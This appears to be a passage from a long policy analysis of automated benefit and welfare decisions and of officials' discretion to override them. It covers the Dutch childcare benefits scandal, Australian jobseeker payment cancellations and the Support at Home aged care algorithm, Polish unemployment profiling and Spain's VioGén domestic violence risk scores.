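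Suppose the mother's childcare costs €12,500 a year and she can prove that she paid €12,250. The table compares her with a high-income parent whose records have the same €250 gap, using the highest and lowest reimbursement rates that Amnesty International gives.

| | Low-income parent | High-income parent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costs reimbursed | 96% | 33.3% |
| Benefit received | €12,000 | €4,163 |
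| Repayment in proportion to the unproven €250 | €240 | €83 |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €12,000 | €4,163 |

If *C* is the total cost, *P* the part the parent can prove and *s* the share reimbursed, a proportionate repayment is *s*(*C* − *P*). The all-or-nothing repayment is *sC*, which is *C*/(*C* − *P*) times as large, or 50 times in this example. The rule was therefore more disproportionate for smaller mistakes. Poorer parents also had to repay more for the same mistake, because they had received more.

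Toeslagen also automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" for parents it had labelled as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. It did this without any verification, and the record excluded them from paying in instalments. A family with several children in day care could easily pass €10,000 without doing anything wrong. The tax authority was using a sum of money, rather than a judgment about the person, to decide whether someone had meant to cheat. According to Amnesty International, it used the €3,000 threshold solely to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

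### Why officials and judges thought they had no choice

Parents could appeal, ultimately to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases. Until October 2019, the court accepted both of Toeslagen's readings of the law. Judges could therefore agree that a repayment was ruinous and still uphold it, because they thought the law did not allow them to consider whether it was proportionate.

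In rulings of 23 October 2019, the court changed its position. It held that parents who could prove part of their costs might be entitled to a corresponding part of the benefit, and that Toeslagen could reclaim less than the full amount when full recovery would have disproportionate consequences. Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions in the meantime, so the statute had allowed this milder reading all along.

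This is the deference condition applied to a rule. An official who thought a recovery unjust was faced with the words "in full" and a line of judgments from the country's highest administrative court that supported the strict reading. He could reasonably assume that the court knew the law better than he did. He would have believed that the law barred him from reducing the debt, although he had more freedom than anyone had told him.

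The judges had less excuse, since interpreting the statute was their job. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that they had failed to protect individuals by concentrating entirely on the rules, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). Another Dutch court, the Central Appeals Tribunal, had already been more flexible about social security fines. From January 2013, a new fraud law set the standard fine at 100 per cent of the amount wrongly received, but in November 2014 the tribunal ruled that the fine must always reflect the seriousness of the offence, the degree of blame and the person's circumstances. Courts usually examine a punishment more strictly than a repayment, so the situations are not identical, but the ruling came almost five years before the Council of State allowed similar considerations in childcare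 benefit cases.

Whether officials deferred to the score is harder to establish. They did not know why an application had scored highly, but this does not prove that they trusted the score. Finding out would require knowing how many of the selected applications officials cleared, and whether they would have treated the same applications more leniently if the model had not selected them. Once an official found a mistake, the strict reading of the law could have ruined the parent even if the official had given the score no weight.

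### The drive against fraud

Politicians had wanted tougher enforcement since about 2011, and their demands grew after what the Dutch press called the "Bulgarian fraud". A criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and opened bank accounts for them. It claimed benefits in their names, gave them some cash and took them home. The fraud exposed the weakness of a system that paid first and checked afterwards. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to find people who organised such schemes. New legislation that took effect in 2014 strengthened the authority's powers to supervise, fine and collect.

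Drawing on the 2020 inquiry, Amnesty International reports that the tax authority also had to justify the cost of its new detection methods by recovering at least that much money from alleged fraudsters. A full recovery could bring in thousands of euros, compared with nothing from a cleared file. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

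The incentive applied to the organisation as a whole. It helps explain why managers would tolerate a harsh rule, but it is not evidence that individual officials feared for their careers if they let a parent off. The evidence for such personal pressure is stronger in Robodebt, where compliance officers were ranked.

The large caseload added to the problem. About 583,000 households received the childcare benefit when the regulator reported in 2020, and the division also handled benefits for rent and health insurance. According to DutchNews.nl, the 2020 inquiry found that the finance ministry ran childcare benefits as a "mass process" and rarely looked at individual situations, even when a mistake was purely administrative. This suggests that the workload condition was met, although officials who believe they must reclaim the full amount have little reason to examine a family's circumstances,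 whatever their workload.

### The legal warning of March 2017

On 13 March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer who coordinated legal advice at Toeslagen, wrote a memo about a group of parents whose benefits Toeslagen had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. She advised that Toeslagen had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents.

Management did not follow her advice. That August, the National Ombudsman reported on the same affair and concluded that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families. The government did not decide on general compensation until 2020. Palmen's memo became public only that autumn, when she also testified before the parliamentary inquiry.

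Palmen had the information and competence to recognise the injustice, but she could only advise. The people who could have acted on her memo had defended the policy. Colleen Taylor was in much the same position a year earlier, when she wrote to the Australian help desk about Robodebt.

Warnings from staff in Dutch government also tended to weaken as they moved up the hierarchy. In its answers to the Tweede Kamer, the 2024 committee quoted an earlier parliamentary committee on how agencies assess whether a new law is workable. A measure that front-line staff had marked red or orange could turn greener at each higher level. When an agency answered "yes, provided that", the conditions often disappeared and only the "yes" remained. Palmen's memo was not one of these assessments, and it did reach management, so this pattern cannot explain why managers set it aside.

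### Investigations that people started

The parents in Palmen's memo had come under suspicion because of their childminding agency. CAF received tips from the police, municipal health services and other parts of the tax authority, for example that a childminder's hours did not add up or that someone had logged in for many applicants from one internet address. Its staff then requested data on every parent connected with the tip and summarised it in a document called a quick-scan. Employees met every two weeks to decide what to do next. They had no fixed policy for this and relied mainly on their own expertise and experience.

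The tax authority told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the model did not choose these cases. But investigators occasionally looked up the risk scores of parents who were already under suspicion, to see whether many of them scored highly. The model could therefore strengthen a suspicion that a person had first raised.

Investigators used nationality more crudely than the model had. In January 2014 they received information about false tax deductions for charitable gifts, involving 120 to 150 people and an internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In response, they requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for benefits, including 6,047 people who had applied for childcare benefit. In their own quick-scan, they found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and location seemed a more likely explanation. The tax authority later accepted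 that the search had been disproportionate.

Amnesty International describes this episode as an investigation of all 6,047 people, which the regulator's evidence does not establish. The tax authority said it had not pursued the Ghanaian applicants after the search, and the regulator could not confirm whether this was true.

A second search, in February 2014, had clearer consequences. Two identity numbers from an earlier fraud case had become active again, and investigators requested data on all 363 Bulgarian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months. They classed 246 of them, about two-thirds, as risky and decided to send them letters.

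### How much of the harm came from the model

If CAF chose its cases without the model, the 232 families in the Ombudsman's report would have lost their benefits even if Toeslagen had never built it. The main evidence that it did is the tax authority's own statement, which calls for some caution. In July 2017 the authority had told the regulator that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, but the director of Toeslagen withdrew this in April 2019 as incorrect or incomplete. Still, the group cases that the regulator describes all began with a tip, and their files show investigators choosing whom to search for.

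The model cannot have caused all of Bouwmeester's 26,000 cases, because the period they cover begins in 2012, a year before the model existed. If the employee's figure of 100 applications a month held throughout 2013 to 2018, the model sent officials 7,200 applications. Even if officials had wrongly branded every one of those parents a fraudster, they would account for little more than a quarter of the 26,000. This calculation is rough, because Toeslagen's own description, with a threshold of 0.8, could mean many more than 100 applications a month, and some parents may have appeared on the list more than once.

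The risk-detection model helped decide which parents an official would examine, and it selected them unfairly, but the all-or-nothing rule determined how much they lost. Without that rule, the mother in Utrecht would have faced a delay and a repayment of €240. She might have escaped attention if the model had not been used, but a parent whose childminder came under suspicion would still have owed the full amount. Bouwmeester therefore overstates the software's role when he describes the whole anti-fraud policy as based on a risk-detection algorithm.

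Removing the model would therefore have helped the people it singled out, particularly those without Dutch nationality. Changing the rule would have kept those people, and the families in group investigations, from losing a year's benefit over a small mistake.

### What the investigations found about nationality, income and human review

The regulator found unlawful discrimination by nationality in both the model and the group fraud investigations. The model gave non-Dutch applicants a greater chance of a manual check without sufficient justification. The documents prove that Toeslagen used the nationality indicator from March 2016, though the tax authority says it began in 2013. The regulator did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. It considered that Toeslagen had not set out to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, and could not have foreseen that using nationality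 would have that effect.

Amnesty International does call it racial profiling, arguing that nationality is part of what defines an ethnic group and that using it to predict wrongdoing presupposes a link between ethnicity and crime. It also cites officials who referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". That remark is serious evidence about those officials' attitudes but weak evidence about the model. People from the Dutch Caribbean generally have Dutch nationality, so the indicator would have counted them as Dutch. Amnesty International itself also says that officials selected these families by hand.

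Accounts also conflict on the role of dual nationality. Bouwmeester writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality. The regulator found that the model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, even if they held another passport. Investigators did, however, request information on second nationalities when they followed up tips. According to DutchNews.nl, the tax office admitted in 2020 that it had subjected 11,000 people to extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. If it did, something other than the model's nationality indicator led to that scrutiny.

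Neither parliamentary inquiry settled what officials had intended. The 2024 committee told parliament that it had not examined their motives and so could not say whether they had deliberately used nationality to single people out. It found that parts of the tax authority freely exchanged personal data, sometimes including second nationalities, without regard for people's right to privacy. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) records that the government accepted the regulator's findings. The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable.

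Amnesty International showed that poorer parents often had to repay more because they had received more. It also reports that the scandal disproportionately affected low-income families and those with an immigrant background. The regulator investigated only nationality. The 2024 committee observed more generally that people who struggle financially depend more on benefits and so encounter complicated rules more often. A rule that ignored income could therefore harm the poorest people most.

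The regulator's finding on human review has consequences well beyond this case, because European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The regulator held that this restriction did not apply to the applications the model selected, since an official reviewed each of them by hand. According to the same report, the official did not know why the model had selected the file. He therefore lacked information he needed to question the selection.

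The 2020 inquiry into how the whole system treated parents criticised the judges and blamed ministers, civil servants and parliament itself. It found that parliament had repeatedly received late, incomplete and incorrect information. In its 2024 response to the second inquiry, the Dutch cabinet repeated the first inquiry's conclusion that the administration of the benefit had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The second inquiry recommended that the law put people at the centre of government action, and that agencies and courts make more use of exceptions for urgent reasons. It also concluded that another such scandal could happen tomorrow, and a member of parliament put this warning to the prime minister in *Vragen van het lid Stultiens (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister-President* (Stultiens, 2024).

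### The families affected, and payments made in error

The number of recognised victims grew far beyond the government's first estimate of several thousand. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000, according to Amnesty International. By June 2026 the government had compensated 44,000 people.

Many of them may not have been victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 had no valid claim, citing internal emails and memos and seven people close to the compensation programme. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises NRC's findings. At the minimum of €30,000 each, these payments would total €600 million.

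The dispute concerns parents whose benefits Toeslagen had supposedly stopped without first sending a "stop letter", which would have given them a chance to respond. The government treated the absence of a letter as proof of bias. Officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received one, and in 2026 the government's audit service confirmed that the records of the letters were accurate. NRC's sources said that successive state secretaries had known of the records but prevented the officials who handled claims from using them. They said senior officials and politicians feared that the government would again be accused of treating citizens unfairly.

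As in Robodebt's manual phase, officials had relevant evidence they were not allowed to use, although this time the error favoured the citizen. The policy had a humane purpose, since parents had failed for years to get the government to believe them. But it replaced one blanket presumption with another and again left officials little to decide.

If NRC's figure is right, at most 24,000 of those compensated were victims under the government's own criteria. Bouwmeester's figure of 26,000 is close, but it counts something different, so neither figure confirms the other. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It said it had believed the letter records were incomplete and had chosen to prioritize the parents' accounts. It also said nobody could establish how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

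## Two later Australian systems: jobseeker penalties and aged care funding

Dutch officials reclaimed whole benefits because they wrongly believed the law left them no choice. Between 2022 and 2024, Australian officials cancelled jobseekers' payments under a similar misunderstanding. Parliament had let them decide whether to cancel, but the agencies in charge never changed their instructions or software to reflect this. In a newer Australian system, which sets older people's funding for care at home, the rules forbid staff to change the result.

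### How a recorded failure led to a cancelled payment

Many unemployed Australians must apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks to receive income support. Since July 2018, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy, Services Australia pays and cancels the benefits, and outside employment services providers set most people's tasks.

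The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the penalties build up. A jobseeker who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit. After three demerits, her provider interviews her to check that the tasks suit her circumstances. After five, Services Australia does its own assessment, and if it finds that she can meet the requirements, she enters the Penalty Zone. Her first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment, and her second costs two. After the third, she loses the payment altogether and must wait four weeks and apply again. Someone with a partner, on A$715.10 a fortnight, would lose about A$1,430 in those four weeks.

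The third failure led to cancellation as follows:

1. An official at Services Australia looked into the failure and considered whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse.
2. If she had one, the official recorded this and her payment continued.
3. If she did not, the official recorded the failure in the computer system.
4. The system immediately cancelled the payment.

Until 8 April 2022 this matched the law, which said that the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty. An amendment that took effect that day changed "must" to "may". The official now had to consider, between the third and fourth steps, whether cancellation was an appropriate response to this person's failure. For example, a jobseeker might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

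An official could prevent the cancellation by accepting an excuse, but the software had no step for recording that the jobseeker had no excuse and should keep her payment anyway.

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, concluded in August 2025 that the cancellations, which affected 964 people, were unlawful. He found that the system constrained officials from using their discretion, and that the officials never considered whether to use it. On paper, a person still made each cancellation, because social security law treats a decision by one of the department's computer programs as a decision of its secretary.

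The officials' instructions did not mention a further decision, so even an official with a whole afternoon for each file and no fear of her manager would probably have recorded the failure and moved on. Workload, incentives and deference to the machine do not explain what these officials did.

Nobody knows how many of the 964 people would have kept their payments if an official had considered whether to cancel them, since officials would have cancelled some anyway. By August 2025 the department was reviewing each cancellation and arranging compensation.

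### Why the agencies thought nothing had changed

The employment department told Anderson that it had intended the amendment to reflect existing practice, so it had planned no changes to its processes. The explanatory memorandum, which sets out a bill's purpose for Parliament, also gave the impression that processes would stay the same. One purpose of the amendment was to support the practice of quickly restoring a payment when an official accepted an excuse soon after a cancellation. But Parliament enacted much broader wording, and the same memorandum said that officials could choose not to cancel where cancellation was "not the appropriate response to the person's failure".

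Neither the department's policy team nor its lawyers connected the discretion with the software. The policy team knew about the software and assumed that the lawyers understood how the automated process worked. The lawyers knew about the discretion and assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. They later said they had never designed that wording to support automated decisions.

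Services Australia nearly discovered the problem. In April 2021 its staff read a draft of the bill, asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met within days, and the employment department then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. Services Australia raised no further concerns, but it could not show Anderson any record of how it had satisfied itself. This looks like the deference condition across a whole organisation, because Services Australia seems to have trusted the department behind the rule more than its own doubts. Anderson also blamed the rushed timetable, since the agencies had about a month to discuss a large bill.

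The agencies' later checks missed the error because they relied on the same assumption. The employment department tested whether its software followed its business rules, but could not show that anyone had compared the software with the statute. Its other reviews mostly examined the content of decisions, such as whether a person deserved a demerit. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions with no legal basis, but they believed automatic cancellation had one. The agreement between the agencies required Services Australia only to supply case studies when the department needed them.

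### Ten months from the first legal warning to the pause

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising the employment department on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice about it and received a draft in March 2024. On 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning, the secretary paused the cancellations. The department made no public announcement at the time and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November.

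Anderson left open whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He was firmer about March 2024, because the draft advice had made the risk close to a certainty. He wrote that by continuing, the department appeared to have passed the risk to jobseekers. It could have paused the cancellations and resumed them if the final advice was favourable, but a jobseeker could not easily recover from a month without income. The department did at least act while the advice was still a draft. In 2018, the officials who received draft advice that Robodebt was unlawful left that advice unfinished and continued the scheme.

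The pause did not cover a separate rule that automatically cancelled payments to jobseekers who failed to meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks. Another 45 people lost their payments under this rule, which the department paused in September 2024. It paused several other penalties in March 2025. In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte completed a review of the software and could give no assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of its decisions.

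Both agencies accepted Anderson's recommendations to them, including that cancellations should not resume until the department was satisfied that its policies and systems complied with the law. He published a second report on 9 December 2025, and the employment department again accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

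### How the aged care tool sets a person's funding

Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services that help older Australians stay in their homes. An assessor interviews the applicant about her physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then uses the answers to assign her a funding level, and another sets her priority, which affects how long she waits.

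There are eight funding levels, ranging from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can raise or lower a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an explainer in the Hindustan Times.

According to HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, assessors had been told that they could apply clinical judgment to the algorithm's outputs, but they lost that ability without public consultation when the programme began. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to remove it was made in the period before the 2024–25 budget, about a year and a half before the launch.

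Officials were still working on the question shortly before the launch. Emails in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show that they circulated "dot points on override", marked as highly important, on 14 October 2025.

Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant, served on the working group that helped design the tool. She says the group wanted it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments, and she considers the final version a betrayal of that intention.

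### What the assessor and the delegate still decide

At the Senate inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked health department officials what assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm and their qualitative input did not count. According to The Medical Republic's summary, the officials answered that assessors were there to run the algorithm.

An assessor might learn that the daughter who cooks for an applicant every day is about to move to another city. He can explain this in a free-text note, but if the algorithm uses only the structured answers, the note cannot raise the applicant's funding.

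The system also retains "delegates", who in Australian administration exercise a legal power on behalf of a department or its head. The professionals in the process cannot replace the automated result on eligibility, funding or priority, although the title "delegate" suggests someone who weighs the assessment and decides what should follow. These professionals help prepare the support plan and approve certain services within the limits set by that result, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). A delegate might therefore decide which services suit the applicant, but not whether her funding is enough to pay for what she needs.

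An assessor who thinks a result is wrong still controls the answers the algorithm uses, and might be tempted to describe the applicant as frailer than she is so that she gets a higher level. No evidence shows whether or how often this happens. But it is an obvious risk of forbidding open disagreement, and it would be harder to detect than an override with a written reason.

### The case for taking discretion away

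The government has a serious argument for a fixed result. If assessors can set or change the level, two people with similar needs may receive very different funding because they live in different places or meet different assessors. The person who receives less may never find out. Families who know how to press their case may also do better than those reluctant to complain. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the health department's position that aged care money is limited and that standardisation lets it share support consistently and equitably.

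Keeping assessors to a common standard is difficult in a programme of this size. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* records that the health department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that carry out assessments. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment.

If the budget is fixed, an assessor who raises one applicant's level of help also leaves less for people in the queue, whom the assessor never meets. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help the system had already approved for them, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. This part of the argument is weaker if something other than money is holding up the queue. The member of parliament Rebekha Sharkie said the government had underspent by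 A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year, and the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed the underspend on providers' limited capacity.

The algorithm also guarantees only that the same answers produce the same result, and two assessors may record different answers for the same person. The questionnaire combines 11 established assessment tools, each with its own error rate. If each tool were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the chance that all 11 were right would be 0.95¹¹, or about 57 per cent. This calculation only illustrates how an assessment can contain an error even when each part of it is fairly reliable. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and many would be too small to change the funding level.

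A rule can also be consistently wrong, for example by underfunding everyone with dementia by one level. According to the Hindustan Times explainer, the best way to develop such a tool is to assess many people, find out what care they need and then check whether that care produces good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Experts instead used the answers to the questions to estimate how much support a person would need. The explainer warns that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would, underestimating cognitive, safety and complex care needs.

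Overrides could help the department find an error of that kind. If assessors in every region kept raising the level of people with dementia, the department would have good reason to examine how the algorithm scored those people. It could also compare assessors' override rates and question those who overrode the result unusually often. It could require written reasons, or a second person's approval, for every override. These safeguards would not remove all inconsistency, but they address the consistency argument while still letting assessors change the result in an exceptional case.

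### What happened when people challenged the result

Older people can ask for a review of their assessment. About 800 people had done so by around April 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, though applicants often did not know the reasoning behind their score. Aged Care Guide later published figures on the review outcomes, while a bill to restore overrides was before the Senate.

| Outcome of the review request | Number |
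|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they either affirmed or altered, or 59 per cent. This share is not the algorithm's error rate, because people with a poor result are the most likely to ask for a review, and some changes may have corrected answers that an assessor had entered wrongly. Still, it is high enough to suggest that the original result needed a closer look. The number of withdrawals is hard to interpret, since people may withdraw because they have resolved the problem, lost hope or become too ill to continue.

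In July 2026 the government announced an escalation route through which assessors could refer a result to the health department if they thought it was wrong. The department decides whether to act on the referral. It described the route as a process for complex cases, so an applicant whose case is simple but whose funding is too low might gain nothing from it.

On 16 October the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027.

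### The Ombudsman's report of October 2026

Anderson had announced an investigation of the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In his report, published on 26 October, Anderson found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. One of his ten recommendations was that Parliament should allow delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests.

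He also doubted that the department understood its own legal framework. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components" of what it had created. He thought a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. Consistency had been the government's reason for removing discretion.

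The department had defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to change the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to Aged Care Guide, the Senate had already heard that nobody trialled the algorithm before its launch. That claim and the department's could both be true if the department tested the questions but not the final rules that convert the answers into a funding level.

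Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". On 6 October, shortly before his report appeared, the department published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels. He welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result. If they could, a family could find out which answer had lowered a relative's funding level and whether the assessor had recorded it correctly.

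He also criticised the department for not enforcing its contractors' quality-control obligations and not checking that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which cites The Guardian's coverage. This weakens the case for the current system, because a poorly qualified assessor can enter poor answers. It also complicates the case for overrides, because an unqualified assessor should not replace the algorithm's result with their own clinical judgment. If Parliament restored the power to override, it could still achieve little unless the department checked assessors' qualifications.

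One family told Anderson that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. A low priority can leave someone like her waiting while her condition worsens, but one case does not establish how common such results are. Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or count how many people received the wrong one. His investigation therefore could not establish that many of the outcomes "were inappropriate", as Orange City Life stated.

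### A power the software omitted and a power the law withdrew

In both systems a person assesses the case and a computer produces the consequence. What prevented that person from changing the consequence was different.

| | Jobseeker penalties, 2022–24 | Aged care funding since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the person assesses | Whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse | The applicant's needs, through set questions |
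| What the computer determines | Cancellation of the payment | Funding level and priority |
| What the law says about departing from the result | The official may decide not to cancel | Staff may not substitute another result |
| What would allow a human decision | New instructions and software | A change in the law, followed by new instructions and software |

The jobseeker officials had formal authority but not real authority, because they did not know Parliament had given them a choice and had no practical way to use it. Better training could have made them aware of the choice, and Anderson recommended annual training in how to exercise discretion. But well-trained officials would still have needed software that let them record a failure without cancelling the payment.

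Aged care staff lack even the formal authority to change the funding level. They know this, and some object to it. Calling someone a delegate in this system may mislead the public more than having no delegate at all, because a family might reasonably assume that a delegate has considered whether the result is right.

People affected by the two systems also have different grounds for complaint. A jobseeker could argue that the cancellation was unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion in the statute. An older person cannot make the same argument about an assessor who failed to override a result, because the rules gave the assessor no power to do so. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the system to Robodebt. The comparison fits the experience of compliance officers who saw that a result was wrong and could not act. But the law never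 permitted Robodebt's averaging, while the aged care rules explicitly ban overrides. The success of the Amato case would therefore be harder to repeat, and the surest remedy is for Parliament to change the rules.

The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties had signed an open letter calling for human oversight. According to the Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill but the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (Cedar News, 26 November 2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms. The committee's interim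 report makes 19 recommendations and calls for an immediate change in the law to allow this at the point of assessment.

An override at that point would help most applicants more than a review months later. The assessor has just seen the applicant's home and heard her answers, and the applicant would not have to understand the scoring or write an appeal. But assessors might hesitate to use the new power if each override required a long report, or if their employer worried about its contract with the department.

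### Australian reform since Robodebt

The same 2022 act that gave officials the discretion over cancellations also required the employment secretary to create a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules for online employment services. The rules had to cover natural justice, human rights, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. The department drafted them and consulted on them in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, the secretary postponed them so that they would be consistent with the government's planned overall approach to automated decisions.

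By August 2025, more than three years after the act, the secretary still had not made the rules. Anderson understood the wish for consistency but thought the secretary should have made them and revised them later if necessary. The rules probably would not have prevented the unlawful cancellations by themselves, because the department believed its existing checks already gave much of the same protection. But they would have required reasonable steps to check the design of automated processes, and the missing discretion was a design fault.

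The Attorney-General's Department has published a consultation paper on reforming the law on automated decisions. In the meantime, the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretion, because the courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. This advice would help an agency that recognises it has a discretion, but the employment department had not recognised the one in its own amendment.

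The government accepted the Robodebt recommendations, but in October 2026 Anderson found that the health department's aged care system did not comply with two of them, one on transparency and review and the other on independent auditing.

The government is also extending a similar approach to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget after an assessment of their needs. Critics already call this "robo-planning". As in aged care, the effect on participants will depend on whether assessors can change a budget that does not meet a person's needs.

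## How often officials overrule risk scores: Poland, Spain and Allegheny County

Officials in Poland, Spain and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could overrule their software, but did so at very different rates. Polish clerks reportedly changed about 0.6 per cent of the profiles that a computer assigned to unemployed people. Spanish police changed about 5 per cent of the risk scores in domestic violence cases. In Allegheny County, child-welfare staff declined to investigate about a third of the reports that software had flagged for investigation.

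An override rate depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on how carefully people check it, so these figures may not rank the three groups by independence. In Allegheny County, an accident let researchers separate the two effects.

### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

In May 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a scoring system that determined which kinds of help an unemployed person could receive, such as training or an apprenticeship, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. Job centres used it from 2014 to 2019, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020). Staff asked each person questions from a computer. The software calculated a score from the answers and other details, then used the score to assign the person one of three profiles.

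Niklas points out in *Profiling the unemployed* that the questions sounded open but accepted only set answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, had 22 options. Suppose a man cares for his sick mother and has just lost his driving licence. Either problem alone might be manageable, but together they rule out most jobs near him. A clerk could learn this by talking to him and still find no answer on the list that described it.

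The software put 2 per cent of unemployed people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third, for people it classed as lacking "employment potential". *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that people in the third profile could not appeal and lost access to most programmes meant to get them into work. A clerk willing to change the profile was therefore their best protection against a mistake.

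Clerks seem to have been a weak check on the tool. They reportedly changed about 0.6 per cent of profiles. Even if every change had moved someone out of the third profile, this would have affected fewer than 2 per cent of the people the tool had put there. Lack of time, fear of a manager and faith in the computer could each produce a rate this low, but the rate does not show which one did.

Clerks had little basis for disagreeing with a profile because the ministry did not publish the scoring rules. If a profile looked wrong, a clerk would have struggled to work out which answer had caused it. Niklas writes that the profiling confused clerks as well as the people they interviewed. The ministry also did not consult other public bodies about the rules. The Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016) criticises this secrecy and argues that the criteria, which included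 disability and place of residence, led to discrimination.

A case study by Mazur found discrepancies between the Polish legislation and the algorithm, and concluded that they reflected political decisions that went far beyond translating the law into code. Clerks who deferred to the profile because they took it to be the law may have been following choices that parliament never made.

### Spain's scores for the risk of domestic violence

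Spain launched VioGén in 2007 to help police protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer asks the woman questions and enters details such as whether the man has made death threats or uses drugs. The software gives more weight to details that research has linked to repeat violence and rates the risk on a scale from none to extreme. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) reports that VioGén has carried out millions of these evaluations.

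The rating determines which protective measures the police consider. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) says that at the lowest levels officers occasionally make discreet checks on the woman, while at the highest they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her home. Judges can also use the rating when they decide whether to grant a restraining order, so a rating that is too low may affect whether she gets one.

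Officers may raise the software's risk rating if they think it is too low. AlgorithmWatch traces the best-known figure on this to a 2014 study, which found that officers kept the automatic rating in 95 per cent of cases. Ten years later, officials gave a similar figure to the New York Times, whose investigation appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either the rate had barely changed or officials were repeating an old number.

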